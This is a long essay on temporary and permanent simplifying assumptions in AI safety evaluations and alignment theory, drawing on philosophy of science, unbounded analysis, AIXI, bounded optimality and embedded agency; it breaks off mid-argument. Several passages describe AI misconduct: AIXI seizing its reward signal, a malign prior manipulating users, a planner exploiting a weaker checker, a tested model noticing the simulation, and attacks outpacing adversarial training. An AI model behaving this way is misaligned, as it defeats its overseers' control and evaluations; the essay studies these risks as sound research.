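# Temporary and permanent simplifying assumptions in AI safety evaluations and theory

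## What makes a simplifying assumption temporary or permanent

A simplifying assumption, or idealization, is a statement that researchers adopt because it makes a model or a test easier to build or analyse, even though they know or suspect it is false or have not checked it. For example, an astronomer computing the Earth's path around the Sun treats the Earth as a point. AI safety research depends on many such assumptions. Researchers test AI models in settings far simpler than the ones in which people will use them, and they reason about imaginary agents far simpler than any real machine. Some of these simplifications will disappear as computers grow more powerful, but others are permanent, so it matters which kind a result depends on.

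Suppose a laboratory tests whether a language model can break into a computer network, and stops each attempt after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. The testers assume that a longer attempt would have ended the same way. They may be wrong, but the assumption is temporary because anyone with more money can raise the limit and check. Now suppose a theorist assumes that an imaginary agent plans with an exact model of its world, and that the world contains the agent. The model then has to include the agent, and therefore also the model inside the agent. This assumption is permanent. More money for hardware would not help, because any hardware the theorist adds to the agent also becomes part of the world that the agent has to model.

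### How a safety evaluation runs

An evaluation starts from a threat, such as a criminal group using a model to break into a hospital's computers. Testers cannot let the model attack a hospital, so they build a proxy task, a safe or cheap task that stands in for the dangerous or costly one. Here it might be a small network of virtual machines with planted weaknesses. The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A bare language model only produces text, so they wrap it in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. They also try different instructions and may train the model further on similar tasks. Then they run the model, usually many times because its output varies, and compute a score, such as the share of runs in which it reached a planted file.

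The score matters only because people use it to draw conclusions about the threat. A low score counts as evidence that releasing the model would not help the criminals much. Developers sometimes write this reasoning out as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The reasoning relies on the simplifying assumptions that the planted network resembles the hospital's in the respects that matter, and that the testers' scaffold is about as good as the one the criminals would build. When the system of interest does not exist yet, researchers may study a small, weak or specially trained stand-in model and assume that what they learn applies to the future system.

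Training compute is the computation a developer uses to produce a model. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses while working on a task. Testers often count inference compute in tokens, and a token budget is the most text a model may read and write on one task before the test stops it. Developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more training compute. More inference compute lets the same model work longer on a task or make more attempts at it.

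### Simplifications with a promise attached

Philosophers of science debated which simplifications are temporary and which are permanent long before anyone ran AI safety evaluations. The usual starting point is Ernan McMullin's *Galilean Idealization* (1985). On McMullin's account, scientists make a problem tractable with assumptions they know or suspect are false, and later scientists gradually add the missing complications back. If the original result still holds, the assumptions were harmless.

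In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) kept McMullin's label and made the expectation of later correction part of its meaning. His example is computational chemistry. Chemists have an equation that determines a molecule's properties, but they can solve it exactly only for the simplest systems. For other systems they calculate approximations, which get closer to the exact solution as computers improve. The remaining error is due to limited computing power, and nobody defends it as valuable in itself.

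Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, cite the philosopher Robert Batterman's remark that there is something paradoxical about scientists defending an assumption now on the ground that they will be able to eliminate it later. A chemist can accept this justification, but it is a bigger problem for a developer who has to decide this month whether to release a model, because next year's larger test cannot inform that decision.

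In what Weisberg calls minimalist idealization, the modeller includes only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon and leaves the rest out permanently. For example, theorists explaining Boyle's law, the rule that the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks, often assume that gas molecules never collide with one another. Molecules do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they did not. On Weisberg's reading, the false assumption is a way of asserting that collisions make no difference, so adding them would lengthen the model without improving the explanation. Weisberg's remaining kind, multiple-models idealization, covers cases in which scientists keep several models with different distortions and learn from them jointly.

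These may not be kinds of idealization at all. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, treats them as functions that an idealization may perform. He shows that a single false sentence can be used to make several different claims, each of which could be true. An economist who writes "exports are zero" may mean that exports are too small to matter for her purpose, that her model applies only to economies that are closed or nearly so, that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version of the model will include trade.

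The exercise applies easily to a safety test on a simulated network that no human defender watches. The testers may have left out the defender because they believe one would hardly change the score, because they intend the result only for unwatched networks, because they could not afford one, or because they plan to hire one for the next round. Only the last reason makes the assumption temporary by intention, and a reader who sees only the set-up cannot tell which reason the testers would give.

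### Permanence by choice, and its critics

Angela Potochnik holds that most of science does not treat idealizations as assumptions to be removed later. In the abstract of *Idealization and the Limits of Science* (2014), she calls them "rampant and unchecked". Her 2017 book, as quoted in Luo and Chua's *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), calls at least some of them permanent, in the sense that removing them for the sake of accuracy "is not taken to be a goal". Her evidence is that scientists often keep using an idealized model when a better one is available. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. Van der Waals's equation includes both, but Potochnik points out in *The Diverse Aims of Science* that the ideal gas law remains central and scientists often use it without correction. Biologists likewise model fairly small populations as infinite, which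 removes genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is, and lets them concentrate on natural selection.

She is explicit that the population example also shows the limit of her claim, since a biologist who wants to study drift cannot assume an infinite population. An assumption is therefore permanent in this sense only for a particular purpose.

Gregory Morgan questions this dependence in his review of Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science*. He argues that if an animal's trait is a side effect of other features and natural selection never favoured it, a biologist who models it as an optimal adaptation misunderstands the trait rather than gaining a different kind of understanding. Potochnik replies that trouble comes when people mistake the idealization for a description of the world. Morgan's worry seems to me the more important one for safety evaluations, because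 the threat determines the evaluator's question, while a biologist has more freedom to pick a question that suits the model.

Potochnik also uses "permanent" for two kinds of idealization that an evaluator needs to keep apart. As Luo and Chua report her argument, scientists keep some idealizations because these bring out the core causes, and cannot eliminate others because of absolute limits on computation or human thought. A research group can choose to drop the first kind but not the second.

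### Why removal is rarely a reversal

Knuuttila and Morgan deny that removing an assumption is usually a matter of replacing its false part with the true one, though both sides of this dispute talk as if it were. They draw on economics, where governments expect usable answers and modellers constantly have to attempt the removal, and they sort the difficulties into four named kinds.

*Recomposing* deals with causes that a modeller has assumed absent, dismissed as too small or held constant. The absent ones may depend on each other, so that adding them changes what was already in the model, and the small ones may have a large combined effect. *Reformulating* deals with the mathematics, which often works only because of the simplification, so removing one assumption may mean rewriting the equations. *Concretizing* means giving an abstract concept definite content. The economist Frank Knight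 gave his rational economic man perfect knowledge and foresight, but came to see that this man had no intelligence at all and was in effect a slot machine. A realistic version would therefore need a mind as well as ignorance. *Situating* means fitting a model to a particular place. Field experiments on poverty that succeed at one site often do less well at another, and Knuuttila and Morgan see no reason to expect a way of removing assumptions that works everywhere.

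Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that many distortions cannot be isolated within a model. Physicists explain patterns of fluid flow with a model in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid. Real fluids are nothing like this, and the model has no single false assumption that could be removed. His main example is the thermodynamic limit, the assumption that a system contains infinitely many particles. The mathematics of freezing and boiling requires a sharp break in the system's behaviour, which the standard equations for a finite number of particles do not produce. Rice concludes that the explanation cannot work without assuming infinitely many particles.

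Luo and Chua side with other philosophers who conclude that a large but finite number is enough and that physicists can do without the infinite one. Specialists have the equations and have examined this false assumption for decades, yet they still disagree about whether it is permanent, so we shouldn't expect it to be easier to judge the assumptions in a year-old AI test.

### Partial checks

Luo and Chua accept that nobody could ever remove a simplifying assumption if doing so required a complete and true description of the system, but they argue that philosophers invented that requirement. Scientists need some assurance that a model's success is no accident. They can get it by showing that the idealized model comes close, in the respects that matter for their purpose, to something more realistic, even if that has idealizations of its own. De-idealization, in this modest sense, means replacing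 a simplifying assumption with something more realistic and then checking whether the result still holds.

Their leading example is the atom that Niels Bohr proposed in 1913. Bohr treated the hydrogen nucleus as fixed, as if it were infinitely heavy, and let the electron circle it on definite orbits without radiating, although classical physics says it should radiate. He also used Newton's mechanics, which holds only for speeds far below that of light. The electron in the lowest orbit moves at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so relativity should change the energies by a fraction of the order of (v/c)², or roughly one part in twenty thousand, where v is the electron's speed and c the speed of light. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version split Bohr's energy levels into finer ones, which matched the fine structure observed in hydrogen's light, and it reduced to Bohr's as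 v/c went to zero. Bohr's main results had therefore not depended on treating the electron as slow. Sommerfeld's atom still had definite orbits and a nucleus without parts.

Luo and Chua call this a de-idealization *within a model*. The simple and realistic versions belong to one family, and a number such as v/c connects them. In the strict form, the ratio f(x)/g(x) of the simplified description to the fuller one approaches 1 as x approaches its idealized value. The gas laws are an example. The ideal law is PV = nRT, for pressure P, volume V, amount of gas n, temperature T and a constant R. Van der Waals's equation is (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a measures the attraction between molecules and b their size. Setting a and b to zero gives the ideal law. Comparing the two also shows that the ideal law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature, and evaluators would want to know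 the same about their own simplifying assumptions.

The method can fail even when the number is available. When cosmologists shrink the cosmological constant, which describes a uniform curvature of empty space, to zero, the energy jumps rather than changing smoothly to its value in flat space. They therefore can't use a very small constant to approximate flat space.

De-idealization *between models* does not need such a number. The first exact descriptions of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and for a long time physicists suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them, where the theory breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities from general conditions that require no symmetry, using different mathematics rather than gradually relaxing the symmetry. Luo and Chua also allow the second model to come from another field, as when physicists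 argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. They concede that this resemblance could be disputed as merely formal.

De-idealization *by measurement* compares a series of predictions with a series of measurements. One success is weak evidence, so the gap between them should narrow as scientists refine the model, and the remaining gap should be stable enough for them to judge when they can ignore it. Bohr's model of the atom did well at first. Its predicted Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, agreed with the measured one to three figures. When experimenters moved to new cases, they found discrepancies that no refinement would remove, and physicists began to abandon the model even before Erwin Schrödinger supplied a better one. Sommerfeld had shown that one of Bohr's assumptions was harmless, but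 not that the others were.

Another of Luo and Chua's cases, the Ising model, shows how little agreement a check by measurement may require. The model is a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also use to describe gases near the point where gas and liquid become indistinguishable. For one quantity, the older theories predicted 3, the Ising model predicted 5.20 ± 0.15, and experiments suggested about 4.2. The Ising model was therefore off by 1.0 and the older theories by 1.2. Luo and Chua count this in the Ising model's favour, but the stronger part of their case is that agreement improved with later refinements.

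Luo and Chua write about physics, but each kind of check they describe has a rough counterpart in AI safety. Testers can raise one quantity in steps and watch the score, examine the same question with a very different test, or compare predictions from a test with what the model did after release. These counterparts are weaker. A physicist can work out the limit from equations as v/c shrinks, while a tester who has raised a token budget four times has only four scores to extrapolate from. Measuring after release is also too late if the outcome to be measured is a catastrophe.

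### Four classes of assumption

None of these authors sorts assumptions in quite the way safety work requires, so this report uses its own four classes, based on their distinctions with one addition.

A *temporary* assumption is one that researchers expect to drop when compute, methods or engineering allow. The token limit and the chemists' approximations are both temporary in this sense. Researchers can be wrong to expect this, and Knuuttila and Morgan's examples suggest that they will often underestimate the work involved.

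Some assumptions are *permanent because nothing can remove them*, however much compute is available. One example is the assumption that a modeller has an exact model of a world that contains the modeller. Since even the thermodynamic limit is disputed, it seems wise to call an assumption this kind of permanent only when someone has proved it, and to check what the proof assumes.

Other assumptions are permanent because researchers choose to keep them. A tester may keep a simulated network small, even when she could build a larger one, because a small network lets her see why the model failed. That reason no longer justifies the small network if someone uses the test score to estimate the danger to a hospital.

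A further class is the *lapsing* assumption, which is true of present systems but becomes false for more capable ones. Testers could safely assume that the weaker language models of some years ago could not tell a test from real use, and they had no reason to list this as a simplification. The philosophical literature has only a loosely similar class, assumptions that hold within a certain range. For example, treating a population as infinite is reasonable for a large herd but not for one that has shrunk to twelve. Physicists in 1926 were studying the same hydrogen atom as Bohr in 1913, but AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable versions, so an assumption can become false even if the test has not changed.

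### Two effects of growing compute

More compute can remove some simplifying assumptions and make others false. A tester with more compute can drop assumptions because she can run each attempt longer, repeat it more often and build a larger network. But using more compute to train the tested system produces a more capable model, which can falsify assumptions that were true only of weaker ones. In Weisberg's chemistry example, only the first effect occurs, because a faster computer improves the calculation without changing the molecule. In AI, cheaper hardware brings both effects at about the same time. A developer who promises to drop a simplification once compute allows may therefore find that the model being tested by then is no longer the kind of system the rest of the test was designed for.

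More inference compute helps both the tester and the model. If the tester allows ten times as many tokens, she no longer has to assume that short attempts are enough, but the model also has more opportunity to explore a simulated hospital network and notice that no nurse ever logs in.

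## Assuming unlimited computing power to find the problems that remain

To work out which simplifications more computing power would remove, a theorist can imagine having unlimited computing power, try to write down a procedure that would solve her problem, and see what still stops her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, calls this *unbounded analysis*. If she succeeds, she has an unbounded solution, which is a fully specified procedure that would solve the problem on a large enough computer, even if nobody could ever build one that large.

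### Forty-seven years of chess

Yudkowsky's main example is chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described a way to play perfectly. The machine follows every legal move, every legal reply and so on to the end of every possible game, and marks each final position as a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards, giving each position the value of the best available move if it is the machine's turn, or of the move that is worst for the machine if it is the opponent's. The search is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

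Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, goes through Shannon's estimate of the work involved. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game of 40 moves gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon wrote, a machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The division actually gives about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

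Shannon therefore turned to designs that would play imperfectly, stopping partway through a game and scoring the position with a formula, largely by counting pieces. One design examines all continuations to a fixed depth, while another follows fewer lines to a greater depth. In May 1997 a descendant of these designs, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov and became the first computer to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament conditions. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the machine owed its strength to brute force and evaluated 200 million positions per second. But that is only about 200 times the speed Shannon had assumed in his estimate, so the hardware alone did not make his perfect player practical. Programmers had found better methods, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips a line of play once it can no longer affect the choice of move. They had also settled for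 an easier goal, since beating Kasparov did not require perfect chess.

In 1836, before anyone knew how to solve chess even with unlimited computing power, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued correctly that a person had to be hiding inside, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no particular move follows from the position. Poe had noticed the branching that makes chess hard, but he had no concept of a search that could deal with it, and more computing power would not have given him one.

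Yudkowsky claims that someone who cannot state a procedure for solving a problem with unlimited computing power does not yet understand what a solution has to do, and that even someone who can may still be decades away from a usable program, as Shannon was. Unlimited computing power was a temporary assumption in computer chess. Programmers dropped it by changing the method and the goal, and nobody ever built the computer that Shannon's perfect player required.

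### The argument as problem relaxation

The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the same idea to decide what to work on. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) compares research to planning a road trip. A driver crossing the United States does not plan around petrol stations, because they are everywhere, but may have to plan around charging points if the car is electric. Wentworth treats computing power and data like petrol stations because both are growing fast. The hard problems are the ones that would remain with any amount of both.

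Wentworth then adds prediction to the problems that unlimited resources would solve. With unlimited data and compute, researchers basically know how to predict as well as possible. One method is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives each program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and combines their predictions using those weights. Wentworth recommends asking what would go wrong if the parts of an AI system that model the world worked like this. He does not expect anyone to build such a system, but uses it to find problems that do not result from poor prediction.

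In the comments he explains the logic as problem relaxation: removing a constraint, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide to the original one. Let S(c) be the set of designs that solve a given problem with at most c units of computation. Every design in S(c) is also in S(∞), since a design doesn't have to use all the computation available. If S(∞) is empty, then S(c) is empty for every c, so a problem that can't be solved with unlimited computation can't be solved on a real computer either.

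The converse fails, as Shannon's perfect player shows. S(∞) contains exhaustive search, but a machine 10³⁰ times as fast as Deep Blue would still be too slow to run it. This weakens the comparison with petrol stations, because a solution that exists only in the unlimited case may require more compute than will ever be available, even though compute is getting cheaper. A researcher who finds an unbounded solution has learned that the obstacle is computational, but she still has to find out how much computation it would take before she calls the assumption temporary.

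Assuming unlimited compute helps to identify which assumptions in an evaluation are due to limited compute. In the hospital example, unlimited compute would remove the token limit, but the tester would still have to assume that her simulated network resembles the hospital's, because she would learn nothing about the hospital by running the same simulation for longer.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's post, gives a more modest reason for assuming unlimited compute. He says good finite algorithms usually approach a simpler ideal as compute grows, and the ideal is often easier to find first. For example, brute-force search is simpler than training a neural network step by step. On this view, an unbounded solution is a convenient starting point for finding approximations, whether or not the problems that remain with unlimited compute are the hardest ones.

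### Who receives the extra compute

John Maxwell objected that some failures do not occur with existing algorithms and are expected only in the limit. His example is the "malign universal prior". Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Those inhabitants might choose their program's outputs to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions. Nobody plans to run Solomonoff induction, so Maxwell was unsure how much this matters. He suspected it depends on whether the failure would appear in any algorithm scaled up far enough or only in this one.

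Wentworth conceded that trouble with one unlimited algorithm does not make a problem hard. In the relaxed problem, designers may use Solomonoff induction but don't have to. If they can avoid the trouble by using something else, the problem is easy with unlimited compute, just as it is easy without. A relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, so if it looks harder, someone has made a mistake. If researchers know of no solution even when every method is allowed, the problem is a good candidate for a hard one, but failing to find a solution is weaker than formally proving that none exists.

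This reply is correct as long as only the people solving the problem get the extra compute. In AI safety, the AI system may get it too. Let S(c, k) be the set of safety methods that use at most c compute and work on a system that uses k compute. Raising c can only enlarge this set, for the reason Wentworth gives, but raising k can shrink it, because a method that controls a weak system may fail on a strong one. A theorist who assumes unlimited compute for both has therefore changed the problem as well as relaxed a constraint, and S(∞, ∞) may be empty even though S(c, k) is not.

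In game theory, assuming unlimited computing power can remove a cooperative equilibrium that exists between limited players. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, cites a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play a known number of rounds. Players with unlimited reasoning power see that they should defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns them nothing, and so on back to the first. Defection throughout is the only equilibrium. But if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds, then by Neyman's theorem an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists. In the simplest case, a player has fewer states than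 there are rounds, so it cannot count to the last one.

Designers can sometimes follow Wentworth's suggestion and decline to give the system more compute. They can't do this when a criminal chooses how much compute to spend on an attack, or when the task requires a very capable system. Wentworth's own recommended exercise also gives the compute to the system, since it involves assuming that the AI's world model is as good as possible. The exercise is a useful stress test, but the relaxation argument alone does not show that something that fails the test will also fail in a real system.

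*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes three ways a safety proposal can depend on a system's capability. A proposal is robust to *scaling up* if it does not rely on the AI being too weak to defeat it. One way to check this is to imagine that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing for. For example, designers may restrict an AI so that its best way of reaching its goal has a side effect they want, but a more capable version may find a way around the restrictions. In this report's terms, such a design depends on a lapsing assumption.

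Robustness to *scaling down* concerns designs that work only if the AI is good enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on those predictions. If the predictions are perfect, it takes only actions that the predicted people approve. If they are weaker, the errors may multiply as the system builds predictions of people on top of one another, and it can end up pursuing what looks like a random goal. Garrabrant asks only that a weakened system fail gracefully, not that it still work. An unbounded solution gives no assurance of this because it assumes perfect prediction.

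The relaxation argument is weakest in the case Garrabrant calls *relative scale*. Suppose one part of a system suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much stronger than the second, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. Adam Shimi, in a comment on Garrabrant's post, doubted that this case is as fundamental as the other two, since designers who train both parts in the same way have no general reason to expect large differences in power. His argument depends on the design, and it does not apply when the two sides belong to different people.

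Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders both gain compute. They attacked language models of different sizes on several classification tasks and found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. Using more compute for an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against models trained on examples of attacks. In all the models studied, attacks improved faster with compute than this training did, although Howe and colleagues think that larger trained models might give the defence the advantage in the long run. The balance therefore depends on how fast each side improves per unit of compute, and a theorist who assumes that both have unlimited compute leaves out these rates.

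### AIXI

The best-known unbounded agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which combines Solomonoff induction with planning. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a numerical reward and then chooses an action. It considers every program that takes actions as input and returns observations and rewards, since any of these might be its environment. It discards the programs that disagree with its history, weights each remaining program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action that begins the plan with the highest expected total reward. No real computer can run this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output.

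AIXI mattered to alignment theorists because Hutter specified it completely. When critics pointed out that it would try to seize control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that they had meant a different kind of agent. Poor prediction cannot explain the failure, since AIXI predicts as well as any agent could. Other capable agents might not do the same, because a designer could choose an agent that does not maximize a reward signal.

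AIXI assumes more than an agent with unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the environment has limited computing power and waits while the agent thinks. Observations and rewards reach the agent, its actions reach the environment, and nothing else passes between them, so the environment cannot damage the agent's hardware and the agent cannot modify itself. Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of unrealistic assumption from the assumption of unlimited computing power. AIXI does not cover an agent that might take a drug that alters its reasoning or drop an anvil on its own head, and Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had a solution for such an agent, even with unlimited computing power.

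A faster computer would bring researchers closer to running something like AIXI. But no amount of computing power can remove the assumption that the agent stands outside its environment, though a better theory might.

### Solutions that are too easy

Yudkowsky describes two ways an unbounded analysis can produce an answer that explains nothing. The first is to simplify away the hard part. Suppose a theorist wants to know how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals, which MIRI's researchers call the tiling agents problem. With unlimited compute, the agent can simulate the successor exactly and see everything it will do before deciding whether to approve it. But an agent must be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this solution works only for successors weaker than their builder, and the interesting case is a successor that is at least as capable. The assumption has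 removed the hard part of the problem, which is how to trust a mind whose actions can't be predicted in detail.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn whatever is wrong with the easy answer into a new requirement. In this case, the agent must approve its successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The theorist can then try agents that reason about their successors by searching through all possible proofs in formal logic. That search is as impractical as the simulation, but when Yudkowsky wrote, nobody knew how to make such agents work even if they could complete it. He took this as a sign that the set-up kept at least one real difficulty, though he admitted that logic might have added an artificial one. Anyone who thinks that agents reasoning with probabilities would avoid the difficulty can try to show how.

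The other failure is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. A theorist trying to solve the anvil problem might write that an action's value equals the expected reward from its ordinary effects plus R, where R is the value of all its effects on the agent's own processing and hardware. Without a way to compute R, nobody could write the program, even for an infinitely large computer, so the theorist no longer has an unbounded solution. Yudkowsky compares this to a chess program with an unwritten module for determining how good a move is.

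He suggests that in both cases the warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. This test is unusually soft for such a mathematical method because nobody can run the code. Errors that a crash or an absurd output would normally expose have to be found by reading.

### Rationality with a compute limit

All these arguments treat the compute limit as a complication that theorists can remove and later put back. Russell and Subramanian argued in 1995 that it belongs in the definition of rational behaviour. They start from the perfectly rational agent of economics and philosophy, which they define by

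f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all functions f from perceptions to actions.

Here E is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of behaving as f prescribes. The trouble is that no machine can carry out most such functions in time. They mention a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. Under tournament rules such a program is not even an approximation to a rational player, since it goes on calculating after its clock has run out. They therefore propose

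l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run.

An agent running this program is *bounded-optimal*, meaning that it does as well as any program could on that machine in those environments. Such a program always exists because a computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected result. A computer with eight megabytes of memory, for example, can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million programs.

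A time limit can change which program is best, as two decision rules from their worked example show. One takes 7 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.7, and the other takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5. With unlimited time, the slower rule is better. Now suppose a deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds, and an unfinished rule earns nothing. The slower rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected reward falls to 0.21, while the faster rule finishes with probability 0.5 and has an expected reward of 0.25. A designer who solved the unlimited problem first and then tried to speed up the solution would have started from the wrong rule.

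The main threat to unbounded analysis as a guide to design is that designs which are rational given enough time may be poor starting points for designs that are rational on a real machine. Russell and Subramanian believe this, but say they have not proved it. They also think John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, was probably right that the young field should first ask what a program could do in principle. Their objection does not affect the logic of relaxation, because a problem that no machine can solve has no bounded-optimal solution either.

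They also define a weaker standard, *asymptotic* bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there is a constant k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, l on a machine k times as fast does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Such a program is basically right and only needs a faster computer. Exhaustive chess search has no such constant, because looking one more move ahead for both sides multiplies the work by about 1,000. The standard is a more exact test of whether a compute limit is temporary than the falling price of compute, provided that a machine k times as fast is affordable.

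The assumption that the designer knows the deadlines is temporary, because a machine four times as fast can make it unnecessary. A designer who does not know the deadline can run programs suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more units of time, one after another. If the program gets a signal when the deadline arrives, this sequence on the faster machine performs as well as a bounded-optimal program built for the actual pattern of deadlines.

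Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for simple agents that choose among fixed rules, using an automated mail sorter as their example, but said they were not yet ready to identify the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer.

### Whether ideal agents are a guide to real ones

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether there is an ideal for real systems to approach. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* dates his phrase "realism about rationality" to that September and notes that people do not even agree on what the dispute is about. Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum with a precise equation, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for a given organism's fitness, even though the concept is central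 to biology. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum, whereas Ngo expected it to be more like fitness, so he was sceptical of theories about ideal agents.

Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, agreed with Ngo that rationality is probably closer to fitness. But he didn't think much follows from this, since biologists study fitness anyway and the theory of evolution explains a great deal. He also disagreed that MIRI's work is a study of reasoners with unlimited computing power. He described its aim as starting with idealized rationality and dragging it down to earth. Logical induction, one of MIRI's main results, describes how a reasoner with limited computation can improve its beliefs about mathematics over time.

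Ngo replied that the starting point may be incoherent. Even a biologist who knows evolutionary theory can't make sense of the idea of a perfectly fit organism, and perfect rationality may be just as poorly defined. He suspected that if AIXI is not worth studying, neither is AIXItl, a version with limits on time and program length. Demski shared the doubts about AIXItl, which he said seemed to force an uncomputable idea into a computable form. But he thought that probability theory and expected utility, which are also idealizations, had already proved useful to gamblers, statisticians and people making everyday decisions.

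Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, shifted the debate to how precise a theory has to be. Engineers can build many layers on top of logic gates because the theory of logic gates almost never goes wrong. Theories of management or political liberty are much less exact. People can use them to improve a company or a constitution, but Shah thought that such theories support only about one further layer. He expected any theory of rationality to be similarly inexact, and real AI systems to be at least two layers above it. Demski agreed that this described their disagreement well. He had answered an earlier version of Shah's argument by pointing to computer security, where a good argument needs only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true, and no exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that these assumptions must be about the system that people actually build.

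That reply seems decisive for a safety case, which has to be about a particular system. It is weaker against the negative use of unbounded analysis, showing that a proposal would fail even with unlimited compute. A theorist doing that doesn't need a tower of layers, but she does need to show that the failure carries over to systems with limited compute.

Ngo now says he holds something very close to the realism he criticized. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as scale-free, so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can inform technical alignment work. If he is right, theorists could check a claim about ideal agents against real firms and governments, which have limited computing power.

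Vanessa Kosoy, who defended the realist side in the 2018 debate, compared an abstract theory of intelligence to complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A programmer can learn from complexity theory what kind of guarantee to hope for, though not which algorithm is best for a task. Cryptographers use it this way, but they still have to check that the theory's assumptions hold for the machine running the code.

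## Proofs that a limit holds at any amount of compute

A proof that a problem has no solution at any amount of compute can show that an assumption is permanent, but only for the problem as stated in the proof. For example, no program can shorten every file and still recover each one exactly, however fast the computer. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter files, so at least two of the originals would compress to the same file, and the program could not recover both. People still compress files every day because most of their files contain repetition and because they accept inexact copies of photographs.

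The limit on compression is permanent, but it applies only when the program must handle every file and the copy must be exact. Users can often drop one or both requirements. The impossibility proofs that alignment researchers cite likewise show that no amount of compute will achieve a particular result if certain premises hold. Before using such a proof to call an assumption permanent, a researcher has to check whether each premise is true and whether anyone could make it false.

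### An agent smaller than its world

The counting argument also applies to an agent modeling the world it lives in. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his mind. Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to change, so she is smaller than that environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. If the world can be in 2ᴺ states and Emmy's memory in only 2ⁿ, with n less than N, then many states of the world must share the same memory contents. Extra memory would not help, because it would be part of the world too.

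Standard theories of learning assume *realizability*, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight and shifts weight towards those that predict well. The probability it assigns to any sequence of data is the sum of the probabilities the hypotheses assign, each multiplied by its starting weight. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, this sum is at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns. The learner's total loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns, therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most log(1/w). With a starting weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits in total, however much data the learner sees. If no hypothesis is true, the learner still does nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but that hypothesis may be badly wrong.

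Unlimited compute does not guarantee realizability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's class of environments, though vast, excludes a world containing a second AIXI.

The counting argument rules out a detailed record of the world but not a short description of it. If a short program generates the whole world, an agent in that world could store the program. The program can include the agent's own code, using a standard technique called quining. Demski and Garrabrant use an agent of this kind to show that a complete description creates a different problem.

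Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get money. It knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the 5 and get 5, so the first half of P would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true.

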